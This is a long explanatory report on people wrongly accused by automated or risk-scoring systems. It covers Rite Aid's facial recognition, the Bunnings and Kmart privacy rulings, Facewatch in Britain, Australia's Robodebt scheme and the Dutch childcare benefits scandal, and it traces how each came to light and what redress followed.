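Customers had been complaining to Rite Aid, but the company kept the system secret. In September 2016 a manager in Los Angeles ordered Tristan Jackson-Stankunas to leave while he was shopping. The manager had a picture of a man accused of stealing from another Rite Aid in 2013. Jackson-Stankunas told Reuters that he and the man in the picture had nothing in common except that both were Black, according to Moguldom. The manager eventually let him pay and go.

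A Reuters investigation published in July 2020 found that Rite Aid had installed facial recognition in 200 stores over about eight years. In the centre of New York and in greater Los Angeles, the stores with the technology were largely in poorer, non-white neighbourhoods, according to an extract in beSpacific's *Rite Aid deployed facial recognition systems in hundreds of U.S. stores*. Fortune (2023) credits the investigation with making Rite Aid abandon the system.

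Even Reuters had trouble finding people the system had affected. Reporter Jeffrey Dastin explained, in remarks reprinted by Talking Biz News, that store staff often couldn't remember the customers' names. Many of those customers probably never learned that staff had approached them because of a face match.

The FTC had already issued an order against Rite Aid in 2010, after television stations found pharmacy labels and job applications in its open rubbish bins. In 2020, the same year as the Reuters report, the FTC began investigating whether the company was complying with that order, according to Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023). The lawsuit and settlement followed in December 2023, more than seven years after Jackson-Stankunas's encounter.

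### What Rite Aid had to do

A judge entered the settlement as a court order on 26 February 2024, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*. The order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The company also accepted duties for any automated biometric security system it might use, which would have included facial recognition after the ban.

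Rite Aid would have to give people individual written notice when it added them to any future system of this kind, and again when it acted against them because of an alert. The first notice would let someone challenge a false entry before a guard approached them. The second would matter more to a person whom the software had confused with somebody else, because they would have no entry and so would not get the first. Rite Aid didn't have to notify the tens of thousands of people already on its watchlist, and it could not have reached many of them because most entries had no name.

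**Answers to complaints.** Rite Aid would have to investigate complaints about actions it took because of such a system and reply in writing. A written reply gives the customer something to show a lawyer, a regulator or another store. The answer may still be unfair, because the company would be investigating itself.

According to the FTC, Rite Aid had to delete the photos and videos from its old system, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them. It also had to tell outside companies that had received the images to delete them. Otherwise, a false entry could survive in another company's copy after the shop had removed its own.

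Deleting a model goes further than deleting pictures, because face-matching software trained on photographs retains what it learned after the photographs are gone. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, explains in *FTC’s Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* (2024) that a business shouldn't keep profiting from products it built with illegally obtained data. The FTC has also used this remedy against the data broker X-Mode, ordering it to destroy location data and the products made from it, unless people consented or X-Mode made the data anonymous or otherwise harmless.

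Deleting the watchlist helps a misidentified customer because the picture that caused the false match can't cause another. Deleting a model mostly punishes the company and deters others, because a replacement trained on lawfully obtained photographs could make just as many mistakes. It is also unclear whether anyone had trained a model on Rite Aid's pictures. Deletion can also destroy evidence a customer would need to sue, including the alert, the two matched pictures and any note of what staff did.

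The order required Rite Aid to stop using a system if it had reason to believe that the system's inaccuracy was contributing to a risk of harm it could not control. This duty would protect people who never complain. It depends on the company measuring its errors, so the order also required Rite Aid to test systems before use and monitor them afterwards. Under such a rule, Rite Aid could hardly have kept using the Bronx picture while its own staff were marking the matches as bad.

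The order did not require Rite Aid to pay the people it had accused, and Mayer Brown notes that the company paid no fine either. This is probably largely because the FTC sued under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 doesn't allow the agency to recover money for consumers. Rite Aid was also bankrupt by the time of the order. Customers could still sue, but they would first have to know that facial recognition was involved.

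Rite Aid filed for bankruptcy again in May 2025 and closed its last 89 stores that autumn (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*). The ban still had more than three years to run. Nobody will have received one of the written notices unless the company adopted another biometric system before it closed. Neither Rite Aid nor the FTC appears to have confirmed publicly that the old images and models were deleted.

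### Bunnings and the Australian tribunal

In Australia, the consumer group CHOICE reported in 2022 that the hardware chain Bunnings, the discount chain Kmart and the appliance retailer The Good Guys were collecting customers' faceprints. On 12 July that year, the national privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC, 2022), announced investigations into Bunnings and Kmart. It said it was also making enquiries with The Good Guys, which had reportedly paused its system.

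These privacy investigations began with a different question from the Rite Aid case. The Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, asked whether the shops were entitled to scan everyone who walked in. A shopper whom staff had wrongly accused would count only as one of the hundreds of thousands of people affected.

The Bunnings case covered 62 stores between November 2018 and November 2021. Kind ruled in 2024 that Bunnings had broken the law by collecting sensitive information without consent. She also found that it hadn't properly told customers about the system, had failed to put adequate privacy procedures in place and had left facial recognition out of its privacy policy.

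Bunnings appealed, and on 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned the finding on consent. Australian law allows a company to collect such information without consent if it reasonably believes this is necessary to deal with unlawful activity or a serious threat to safety. According to Gadens, an Australian law firm, the tribunal judged whether Bunnings' belief was reasonable by asking whether the system worked, whether the company had less intrusive options and whether the benefits justified the intrusion.

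Bunnings had strong evidence on all three. Its store staff faced threats or abuse at least every two to three days, and customers could pick up axes and screwdrivers from the shelves. If a face didn't match anybody on the list, the system deleted it within about four milliseconds. The tribunal still counted scanning those faces as collecting personal information, so a shop can't avoid privacy law by deleting them quickly.

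The tribunal upheld Kind's other findings. Bunnings had argued that mentioning facial recognition in its privacy policy would warn offenders, but the tribunal thought a warning might deter them. The tribunal also ruled that Bunnings should have formally assessed the risks in writing, a point the OAIC stressed in its response.

False matches played a small part in the ruling. Bunnings staff checked matches before acting, and the tribunal accepted that this adequately reduced the risk. That may be too optimistic, since staff in the New Zealand supermarket trial approached the wrong people despite similar checks. The tribunal also treated the possibility of a false match as a reason to tell customers about the cameras. Such notice helps someone who has been thrown out, because they at least know that a computer may have been involved.

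Kind didn't appeal. She told retailers to treat the ruling as "a useful case study, rather than a green light", according to the OAIC.

### Kmart and refund fraud

Kmart had a weaker case for using facial recognition, which it ran in 28 stores between June 2020 and July 2022, mainly to catch people returning goods fraudulently. The system captured everyone's face as they entered, and again if they went to the returns desk. According to KHQ, another law firm, staff also put people on a list because of suspicious footage or behaviour, and all the stores shared that list. An honest customer listed by one store could therefore have faced suspicion when asking for a refund at another.

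In August 2025 Kind ruled that Kmart's facial recognition system was neither necessary nor proportionate, according to Bright Law's *Privacy and facial recognition technology*. SBS News' *Unlawful* reports that she weighed the estimated value of the fraudulent returns and Kmart's profits against the effect on customers' privacy, and thought the system had been of limited use. She also found that Kmart had not told customers enough about the system.

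Kind ordered Kmart to publish a prominent apology on its website, according to iTnews' *Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy*. In a public apology, the company acknowledges that it treated its customers badly as a group, but no particular customer learns from it that staff were wrong to suspect them. Kmart disputes the decision, and the OAIC expects the tribunal to hear the case in early 2027. The Bunnings ruling may help Kmart on the law, but refund fraud is harder to present as a threat to anyone's safety.

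### What Australian shops should do now

The regulator's current advice is in the OAIC's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), which it updated in July. Much of it is about whether a shop may install a system at all, but some of it would help a misidentified shopper:

- The shop should keep its watchlist accurate and up to date, test how often the system is right, and consider having a person verify matches.
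- It should have procedures for assessing false positives, handling complaints and giving people access to their data.
- If someone asks it to correct their data, it must respond within a reasonable time, in most cases no more than 30 days.
- A shop that hires an outside company to run the system remains responsible for making sure it complies with the Privacy Act.

The last point would spare customers some of the confusion that British shoppers have faced when a shop and its supplier each referred them to the other. The right to correction helps people whom staff have wrongly listed, but not those who merely resemble a listed shoplifter, who need the shop to remove or replace the picture that keeps matching them, or to raise the alert threshold.

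The OAIC also asks shops to consider how they will notify people they add to a watchlist. This is weaker than the individual written notice required by the Rite Aid order, because a shop might decide that a sign at the entrance is enough.

From 10 December 2026, Australian organisations must also disclose in their privacy policies if they use computer programs to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. The OAIC suggests that a shop consider whether its system limits access to essential goods or premises. Being turned away from the only local pharmacy might well count as a significant effect. The customer would learn about the system in general from the policy, but not why it had flagged them.

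### Britain's decision not to act

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, investigated Facewatch and found in 2022 that it had breached data protection law. Facewatch made changes, and in March 2023 the ICO decided to take no enforcement action. It accepted that the company had a legitimate purpose in preventing and detecting crime.

Facewatch agreed to focus on repeat offenders and people who had committed significant offences, to appoint a data protection officer and to avoid listing vulnerable people. A narrower watchlist should lead to fewer accusations over trivial or doubtful incidents. But the accusation over paracetamol at Home Bargains came later, so it is unclear how much narrower the list became.

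The years of litigation in Australia suggest that negotiated changes can come faster than a contested order. But the changes Facewatch agreed to didn't give wrongly listed shoppers a written notice or a deadline for an answer. Because the ICO issued no order, it can't enforce those promises directly. If Facewatch broke them, the ICO would have to show that the company had broken the general law again.

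The ICO published guidance on biometric recognition in 2024 for shops, employers and other organisations. The ICO expects them to assess the risks before they install a system, including the risk that errors or bias will harm people. As in Australia, the guidance is mainly advice about running a system lawfully.

A misidentified shopper can also complain to the ICO directly. The ICO can order a company to correct or delete personal data, but it can't award compensation, which usually takes a settlement or a court claim. It can also be slow, as Byron Long found after B&M wrongly accused him. But unlike Long, the ICO could find out how the false report got through Facewatch's review and whether the same thing has happened to other people.

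| Regulator and company | Trigger | Finding | Duty imposed | Money to victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, Rite Aid | Reuters report and FTC inquiry, both in 2020 | Alleged unfair use of facial recognition; settled without a trial | Five-year ban, deletion of images and models, written notices and replies, shutdown if the risk of harm can't be controlled | None |
| OAIC, Bunnings | CHOICE report, 2022 | Scanning without consent allowed on appeal; failures of notice, governance and privacy policy upheld | Proper notice, privacy procedures and privacy policy | None reported |
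| OAIC, Kmart | CHOICE report, 2022 | Scanning unlawful; under review | Public apology | None reported |
| ICO, Facewatch | ICO investigation | Breaches of data protection law | No order; Facewatch agreed to changes | None |

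## How did Australia's Robodebt scheme raise false debts, and how was it undone?

In the Robodebt case, the Australian government itself made the false accusations. Between July 2015 and November 2019 it claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 current and former welfare recipients, according to Beach, the judge who approved the latest settlement. Some recipients got their debts corrected, but the government gave up the method only when it faced a test case and a class action in the Federal Court.

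### How income averaging creates a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so someone with irregular work can be entitled to the full amount in one fortnight and nothing in the next. The tax office's figures covered longer periods, and Robodebt turned them into fortnightly averages.

In a simplified example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job, correctly reports no income for the next 13 fortnights and receives a benefit of A$550 in each. She may earn A$100 a fortnight before the benefit falls (the "free area"), and then loses 50 cents of it for every dollar above that (the "taper"). Because she earns nothing while on the benefit, she is entitled to the full A$550.

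Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each. For every fortnight on benefit, the system calculates an overpayment of

0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450

Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

A man who earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, and hid it while claiming the same benefit for 13 fortnights, really would owe A$5,850. His annual earnings are the same as hers, and averaging discards the information about when each of them earned the money, so it can't distinguish the two.

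A mismatch could still justify asking questions, since Centrelink had overpaid some people. The false debts came from what the system did when it didn't get a satisfactory answer.

### The recipient had to disprove the debt

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the judgment approving the first Robodebt settlement, sets out the steps. The system automatically wrote to the recipient about the mismatch and set a deadline for confirming or updating the income figures. If the recipient sent too little information or none, the system sent a second letter demanding repayment.

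The woman in the example would need payslips or bank statements showing when her employer had paid her. Murphy found that people often struggled to produce these because the period could be several years earlier. Others never saw the letters. Deanna Amato, for example, had moved house. Some couldn't respond because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Centrelink was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them more help, but the file markers identifying them often lapsed.

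The system treated silence as if it confirmed the debt. But failing to answer a letter is no evidence of when someone worked.

If the person didn't pay, the government could take the money from future benefits, a tax refund or a bank account, and add a penalty. It also used private debt collectors. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost the A$11,500 in her bank account when Centrelink took it without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026).

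### Warnings before and after the launch

In late 2014, before the government sent any letters, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging income might conflict with the legislation, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. Policy staff added that a debt calculated by averaging might be wrong.

The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink and had proposed the scheme, passed on the warning in February 2015. In a document to ministers, it noted that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed the document on 20 February. By 3 March officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that left out averaging and the legal risk, and falsely stated that the government would go on assessing income in the same way. Cabinet approved the scheme, which was part of a package that the government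 expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

In 2016, recipients began winning cases at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which independently reviewed government decisions. Murphy counts about 29 decisions up to 30 May 2017 in which the tribunal rejected averaging as the basis for a debt.

The scheme was also under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Around that time, volunteers started #NotMyDebt, an online campaign that collected recipients' accounts of false debts. People who had assumed the mistake was theirs could see that others had received similar letters. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, used information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism. The later Royal Commission, a public inquiry that could compel evidence, called this an abuse of power.

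The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, reported on the scheme in April 2017. The Ombudsman called for clearer letters and more help for recipients, but did not settle whether averaging was lawful. The Royal Commission found that deception involving the Department of Social Services had shaped the report. Anti-corruption investigators confirmed nine years after the deception that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. The Ombudsman could have stopped Robodebt early, but had to rely on the departments for documents and honest answers.

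In the Commission's view, the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at the start of 2017, but it ran for almost three more years.

### Why individual wins did not stop it

A win at the tribunal removed only that recipient's debt. The decision didn't bind the government in other cases, and the tribunal didn't publish its first-tier decisions, so others with the same problem couldn't find and cite them.

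The government could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public, but it didn't. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission found that the Department of Human Services had "felt free to reject the reasoning" in the rulings, while the lack of appeals shielded the Department of Social Services from bad publicity.

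The government also had little financial reason to contest its losses and risk a ruling on the method. The average debt was about A$4,100, so 29 losses would have cost roughly A$120,000, while the scheme collected about A$751 million. The government may not have made that calculation.

The rulings didn't reach everyone in government who needed them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at the Department of Human Services, admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read a key 2017 decision that robodebts were legally unenforceable. Recipients had to go through internal review before they could reach the tribunal.

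When recipients found their payslips, Centrelink recalculated the debt, sometimes to zero, and nobody had to decide whether it should have raised the debt. This had the same effect on the scheme as when recipients won a ruling.

Lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid therefore took test cases to the Federal Court. The government avoided a ruling in the first, Madeleine Masterton's, by cancelling her debt. A ruling was probably harder to avoid in the second, Amato's, because she could still claim interest on the tax refund the government had taken.

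On 27 November 2019 the government agreed to a court declaration that its demand to Amato was invalid because the information before the decision-maker could not show that she owed the amount claimed. The declaration covered only one debt of less than A$3,000, and the government had conceded without a contested judgment. But the same reasoning applied to every debt based on averaging alone, and the concession was public.

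Amato's case was only partly responsible for undoing the scheme. Gordon Legal, a law firm, had filed a class action eight days earlier, which the government couldn't end by cancelling one person's debt. The government also announced in November that it would stop raising debts solely through averaging. The test case and the class action put the same pressure on the government, because either could have led to a public ruling on the method.

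### Refunds and the first settlement

The concession did not immediately lead to refunds for anyone else. In its February 2020 defence to the class action, the government no longer argued that averaging justified the debts. It still denied that it had to return the money, arguing in part that some recipients had been overpaid.

In May 2020 the minister for government services, Stuart Robert, announced refunds. They began on 27 July, eight months after the concession, and the government reduced unpaid debts to zero. By the time it settled the class action, it had refunded A$707.9 million.

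The two sides reached that settlement in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. The government agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, without admitting liability. The refunds covered the money it had taken, so the settlement mainly covered interest. After the A$8.4 million in legal costs that Murphy approved, about 394,000 people shared the rest, or roughly A$260 each.

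About 202,000 other members of the class received nothing. Centrelink had calculated their final debts from payslips and other information they had supplied, and Murphy thought they would probably lose at trial. They still gave up the right to sue over the scheme, except for objectors he allowed to leave the class action.

Murphy approved the deal in June 2021. He called Robodebt a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew it was unlawful. He wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

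### A further A$475 million

The government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022, and the commission reported on 7 July 2023. It made thousands of documents public, many of which the class action's lawyers had not seen when they settled.

Two class members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied in September 2024 to appeal against the 2021 settlement. They wanted to claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to it, and that they knew of or recklessly ignored the likely harm. The new documents could help to prove this, which Murphy had thought doubtful.

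The appeal never reached a hearing. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, as Rowland announced in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*. Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. He thought the case for misfeasance was stronger from 2017, because by then the problems were well known.

Eligible people can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment:

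- Someone who repaid a debt that was wholly false, or more than a later recalculation showed they owed, can take A$1,750 without providing evidence.
- Someone who repaid nothing, or no more than they turned out to owe, can take A$1,000 if they show that the false debt caused them a loss.
- An individual assessment can cover further financial losses, up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness and up to A$20,000 for some other personal harm. There is no cap on aggravated damages, which compensate for especially bad treatment.

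If a false debt contributed to someone's death, people close to them can claim for psychiatric illness the death caused them, which the 2021 settlement did not provide for. As in 2021, people whose debts Centrelink always calculated from their own records receive nothing.

### Registration and payment

To claim, people had to register by 6 March 2026, though Beach also accepted late forms sent in by 15 May. Only about 34% of the class registered. Nobody had needed to register for the 2021 payments.

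Beach thought the figure showed neither support for the deal nor opposition to it. He accepted that many class members probably have trouble with any kind of bureaucracy, but considered registration appropriate for a more complicated settlement. Registration is reasonable for individual assessments, which depend on evidence only the claimant has. It is harder to justify for the A$1,750 payment, because the government's records show who repaid a false debt. People can lose their compensation by missing a letter about the settlement, just as people acquired debts under Robodebt by missing one. Any settlement money left over goes back to the government.

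According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated on 21 October 2026, Gordon Legal expected to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. The page didn't report that any had been made. Individual payments should start in mid-2028, about nine years after Amato's case resolved the dispute over averaging.

OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that Parliament passed a law in September 2026 to protect the compensation payments. The government planned that they would not count as income for welfare benefits or go towards repaying other government schemes, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. An income tax exemption was to follow. However, Services Australia still asks people on benefits to report changes in their bank balances, so any compensation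 they save could affect a later benefit payment.

Omni Bridgeway, the company that funded the appeal, also takes a share of the compensation. It committed about A$6 million and asked for A$71.25 million, of which Beach allowed A$35 million. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the company has appealed over its payout. If it won the full amount, victims would receive A$36.25 million less. Still, Beach accepted that without the company's money there might have been no second settlement.

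### Why the published totals differ

Press reports give anything from A$112 million to A$2.4 billion as the cost of Robodebt, because they count different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| A$1.763 billion | False debts claimed from about 433,000 people, later cancelled |
| A$751 million | The part that the government collected, from about 381,000 people, and promised to refund |
| A$112 million | The first settlement, including legal costs |
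| A$475 million | Compensation in the second settlement, before the funder's share |
| A$548.5 million | The whole second settlement, with up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration |

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which matches the total of the cancelled debts and both settlements. But the government never collected about A$1 billion of those debts, and it had no right to demand that money. Refunds and settlements come to about A$1.4 billion, more than half of which is recipients' own money being returned.

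Counts of victims vary for similar reasons. The class action covered about 648,000 people, including those whose debts Centrelink had based on payslips. Prime Minister Albanese's statement on the inquiry, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, referred to more than 500,000 victims without explaining the figure. The 433,000 in the two judgments is the best count of people who received an unlawful debt. SBS News reports about 125,000 registered claimants, up from about 116,000 by March.

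### What happened to the officials

The Royal Commission found that one minister, Morrison, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the warning about the law had disappeared from the proposal. He and another minister, Tudge, rejected the findings against them.

The Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed section of its report. The NACC at first declined to investigate because the inquiry had already examined their conduct and the NACC could not impose sanctions, according to Curtis's *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*. But it began an investigation in April 2025, almost two years after the referrals, according to The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026).

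In March 2026 the NACC found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corruption and referred no one for criminal charges. De Somerville called that decision "grossly disappointing".

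Both findings concern lies to other parts of the government. They help explain why the internal warnings and the Ombudsman's inquiry failed, but neither official was found corrupt for the decision to keep sending out debts after the tribunal had rejected them.

### What the Royal Commission recommended

The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, under which people would have a clear way to seek a review, departments would explain in plain language where they use automation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems.

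Other recommendations address the individual wins that did not change the scheme. Under them, the tribunal's successor would publish important first-tier decisions on social security, and the departments would bring significant rulings to the attention of senior officials. Publication would have let later recipients cite the 29 decisions and let journalists count them, but it wouldn't have forced the government to follow them. That would require a duty either to apply a ruling to everyone in the same position or to appeal it.

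The Commission also wanted Services Australia to stop collecting a debt while the person is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows collection. This would help even people who eventually lose the dispute, because they could look for old payslips without having to make repayments at the same time.

The government accepted the Commission's two main recommendations on automation, but these committed it to little because they only asked it to "consider" a new law and a new body. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed both as "ongoing" in November 2024, along with the new policy on debt collection. In March 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated government decisions in her *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

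## How were people wrongly accused of benefit fraud in the Netherlands, Michigan and elsewhere, and what were they repaid?

The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and Michigan's unemployment agency did much the same to people who had lost their jobs. In Michigan, a computer issued many of the fraud findings by itself. In the Netherlands, software selected some parents for checks, but officials made the accusations, and a harsh repayment rule made the debts large. Both governments have paid compensation, though the Dutch were still far from finished in late 2026.

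### What the Dutch risk model did

Dutch working parents receive a childcare benefit in advance, based on their expected income and hours of care. The tax office checks the real figures later and can ask for money back. Parents pay part of the cost themselves, so they need contracts, invoices and proof of payment, sometimes from years earlier.

From 2013 the office used a risk classification model to score applications, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled this unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials doing the checks didn't learn why an application had scored highly.

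So the model affected who came under suspicion, though it didn't find anyone guilty of fraud. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 parents, one parent in ten makes a small mistake. If officials check 5% of the first group and 20% of the second, they will find about five mistakes in the first and 20 in the second. If they then treat each mistake as fraud, the second group will seem four times as dishonest.

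Dutch News (2024) reports that the office targeted families with dual nationality or a migrant background. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has ruled on 31 parents' complaints of racial discrimination, finding indirect discrimination in 27 cases, direct discrimination in one and none in three, according to the finance ministry's progress report on the repair operation (Ministerie van Financiën, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). Those parents chose to complain, so the results don't show how common discrimination was among all the families.

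### What officials and the repayment rule did

Many parents came under suspicion without any risk score. In 2013 the tax office set up a team to look for childminding agencies that helped clients commit fraud. If the team suspected an agency, it could stop the benefits of all the parents who used that agency.

Officials now decide whether the tax office was biased against a parent by looking for five kinds of conduct. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament from July, lists them:

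- stopping the benefit without assessing the individual case
- demanding too wide a range of documents
- running a "zero tolerance" investigation of the parent
- noticing that something was missing and not asking for it
- refusing or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity

Officials could do all of this without an algorithm. They also had a blacklist, known as FSV, which held about 270,000 people. An unproven suspicion was enough to put someone on it. In 2022 the data protection authority fined the tax administration €3.7 million over the list. Officials could separately attribute a parent's debt to "intent or gross negligence", which barred the parent from getting a personal payment plan.

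The all-or-nothing repayment rule did the most financial damage. Suppose a year of childcare cost €12,000, of which the benefit covered €10,000, and the parent could prove payments of only €11,500. She would have owed about €417 if the office had reduced the benefit in proportion, but under the rule she owed the full €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019, so a parent could lose her case even if she showed that her mistake was trivial.

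Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) describes parents who had to repay all the benefit they had ever received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes. Marriages broke up and families lost their homes. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, although that number doesn't show how many removals the debts caused.

### How the affair came to light

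In 2014 the tax office's fraud team stopped the benefits of several hundred parents who used one agency in Eindhoven. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, had enough similar cases to see that the office was treating her clients as a group, which a parent with one unexplained demand would have found hard to work out. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported that the office had treated 232 of the parents unfairly and recommended compensation.

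One of the tax office's own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, had already given similar advice. In March 2017 she wrote in an internal memo that the office had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors didn't follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Palmen is now the state secretary, or junior minister, in charge of the repair operation.

Dutch News credits the broadcaster RTL with exposing the affair in 2018. The newspaper Trouw also investigated it, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept pressing ministers for documents. The data protection authority could inspect the tax office's systems and so established that the risk model used nationality, which a parent's own file would hardly have revealed.

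Parliament then held an inquiry with hearings under oath. The Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee published its report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), that December. Ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part in the injustice, according to Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

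### The €30,000 payment

In December 2020 the Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, so that it could pay people before working out exactly what each had lost. Parents had until the end of 2023 to apply, though officials allowed a few to apply late. In total, 69,577 parents applied.

Each application went through a quick first check, then a full assessment in which a caseworker reconstructed what had happened in each year and listened to the parent's account. Recognised parents get back the benefit they wrongly lost, plus 25% of that amount for financial harm. They also get €500 for every half-year from the first bad news to the decision on their case.

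A parent who wrongly lost €12,000 and waited ten years would be due €12,000 + €3,000 + €10,000 = €25,000, before interest and legal costs. The minimum raises this to €30,000. If she had lost €40,000, she would get €60,000.

By the end of 2025 officials had recognised 43,753 parents, or 63% of the applicants, and awarded them just over €1.7 billion, an average of about €40,400 each. Around 60% received the €30,000 minimum, according to the finance ministry's answers to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer (2026)).

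The minimum is generous to a parent who lost €500. It spares the government long arguments over small sums and parents a search for old receipts. But officials still have to decide who is a victim, and that took far longer than the promise suggested. They had finished 1,607 assessments by April 2021 and reached 69,218 only at the end of 2025.

The quick check was also unreliable. About 14,740 parents, a third of all those recognised, failed it but passed the full assessment, where officials had more time and information. Another 5,286 people dropped out after failing the quick check, and some of them may have been entitled to €30,000.

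Parents could object to the decision. By the end of 2025 the authorities had received 19,903 objections to the various schemes and closed 11,200. They upheld, at least in part, 37% of the objections they ruled on. Nearly half of the closed cases ended without a ruling, often because the two sides settled.

### Debts, children and former partners

A parent who received €30,000 but owed money to several creditors would soon have lost it to them. The government therefore wrote off about €1.06 billion that affected families owed to public bodies, and paid €215.8 million of their overdue private debts. It didn't take over informal loans, but a mother who had borrowed from her sister, for example, could claim for the loss that had made her borrow.

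Children of recognised parents receive up to €10,000, depending on their age, and 115,368 children had been paid by the end of 2025. Former partners can also receive €10,000.

These schemes help explain why the budget for the whole operation, from 2020 to 2028, stood at €11.3 billion in February 2026, or about €258,000 for each recognised parent. By October it was approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The budget covers payments to families, help from local councils and the repair authority itself, which had the equivalent of 1,889 full-time staff.

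### Claims for further losses

Some parents lost a house, a business or their health, and the standard formula doesn't cover those losses. They could take them to a committee that assessed actual damage, but it worked slowly. In January 2025 an advisory group under Chris van Dam, who had chaired the parliamentary inquiry, warned that full recovery could take 15 to 20 years and described the process as an "unclear and unworkable tangle" (NL Times, *Benefits scandal compensation could take 20 years if gov't doesn't intervene*, 2025).

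The government followed its advice to offer two main routes. Parents can tell their story to SGH, a foundation started by Princess Laurentien, which uses it to work out the damage. Or they can enter their losses themselves on MijnHerstel, a government website. Both routes use the same list of fixed amounts.

SGH had planned 14,000 settlements for 2025 but reached about 1,300. In two-thirds of the 1,411 settlements after its pilot phase, the parent received more than €60,000 on top of the earlier compensation. Parents with the worst losses may have settled first, so later awards could be smaller.

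By 1 June 2026, more than 20,000 parents had claimed for further losses, and the finance ministry expected about 26,000 in total. It wanted to compensate all of them by the end of 2027. In September, SGH was finishing around 300 claims a month and needed to finish at least 675 to meet that deadline, according to a news agency report in Dagblad010, *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). At 675 a month, SGH would finish roughly 10,000 claims by the deadline, which would take almost three years at 300 a month.

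MijnHerstel can make an offer after a month. SGH takes about three times as long, but four in five parents choose it. Perhaps they want somebody to listen to them, or don't trust a website run by the government that accused them. Some also have to wait before SGH starts. In the parliamentary questions *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, Moinat (2026) cites a wait of 180 days reported by Trouw.

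By mid-October the operation looked unlikely to meet the deadline, though Palmen still hoped to finish by the end of 2027. She told parliament that a year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

### Did the Dutch government pay the wrong people?

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. If nearly half the recognised victims were wrongly compensated, the mistake would have cost at least €600 million.

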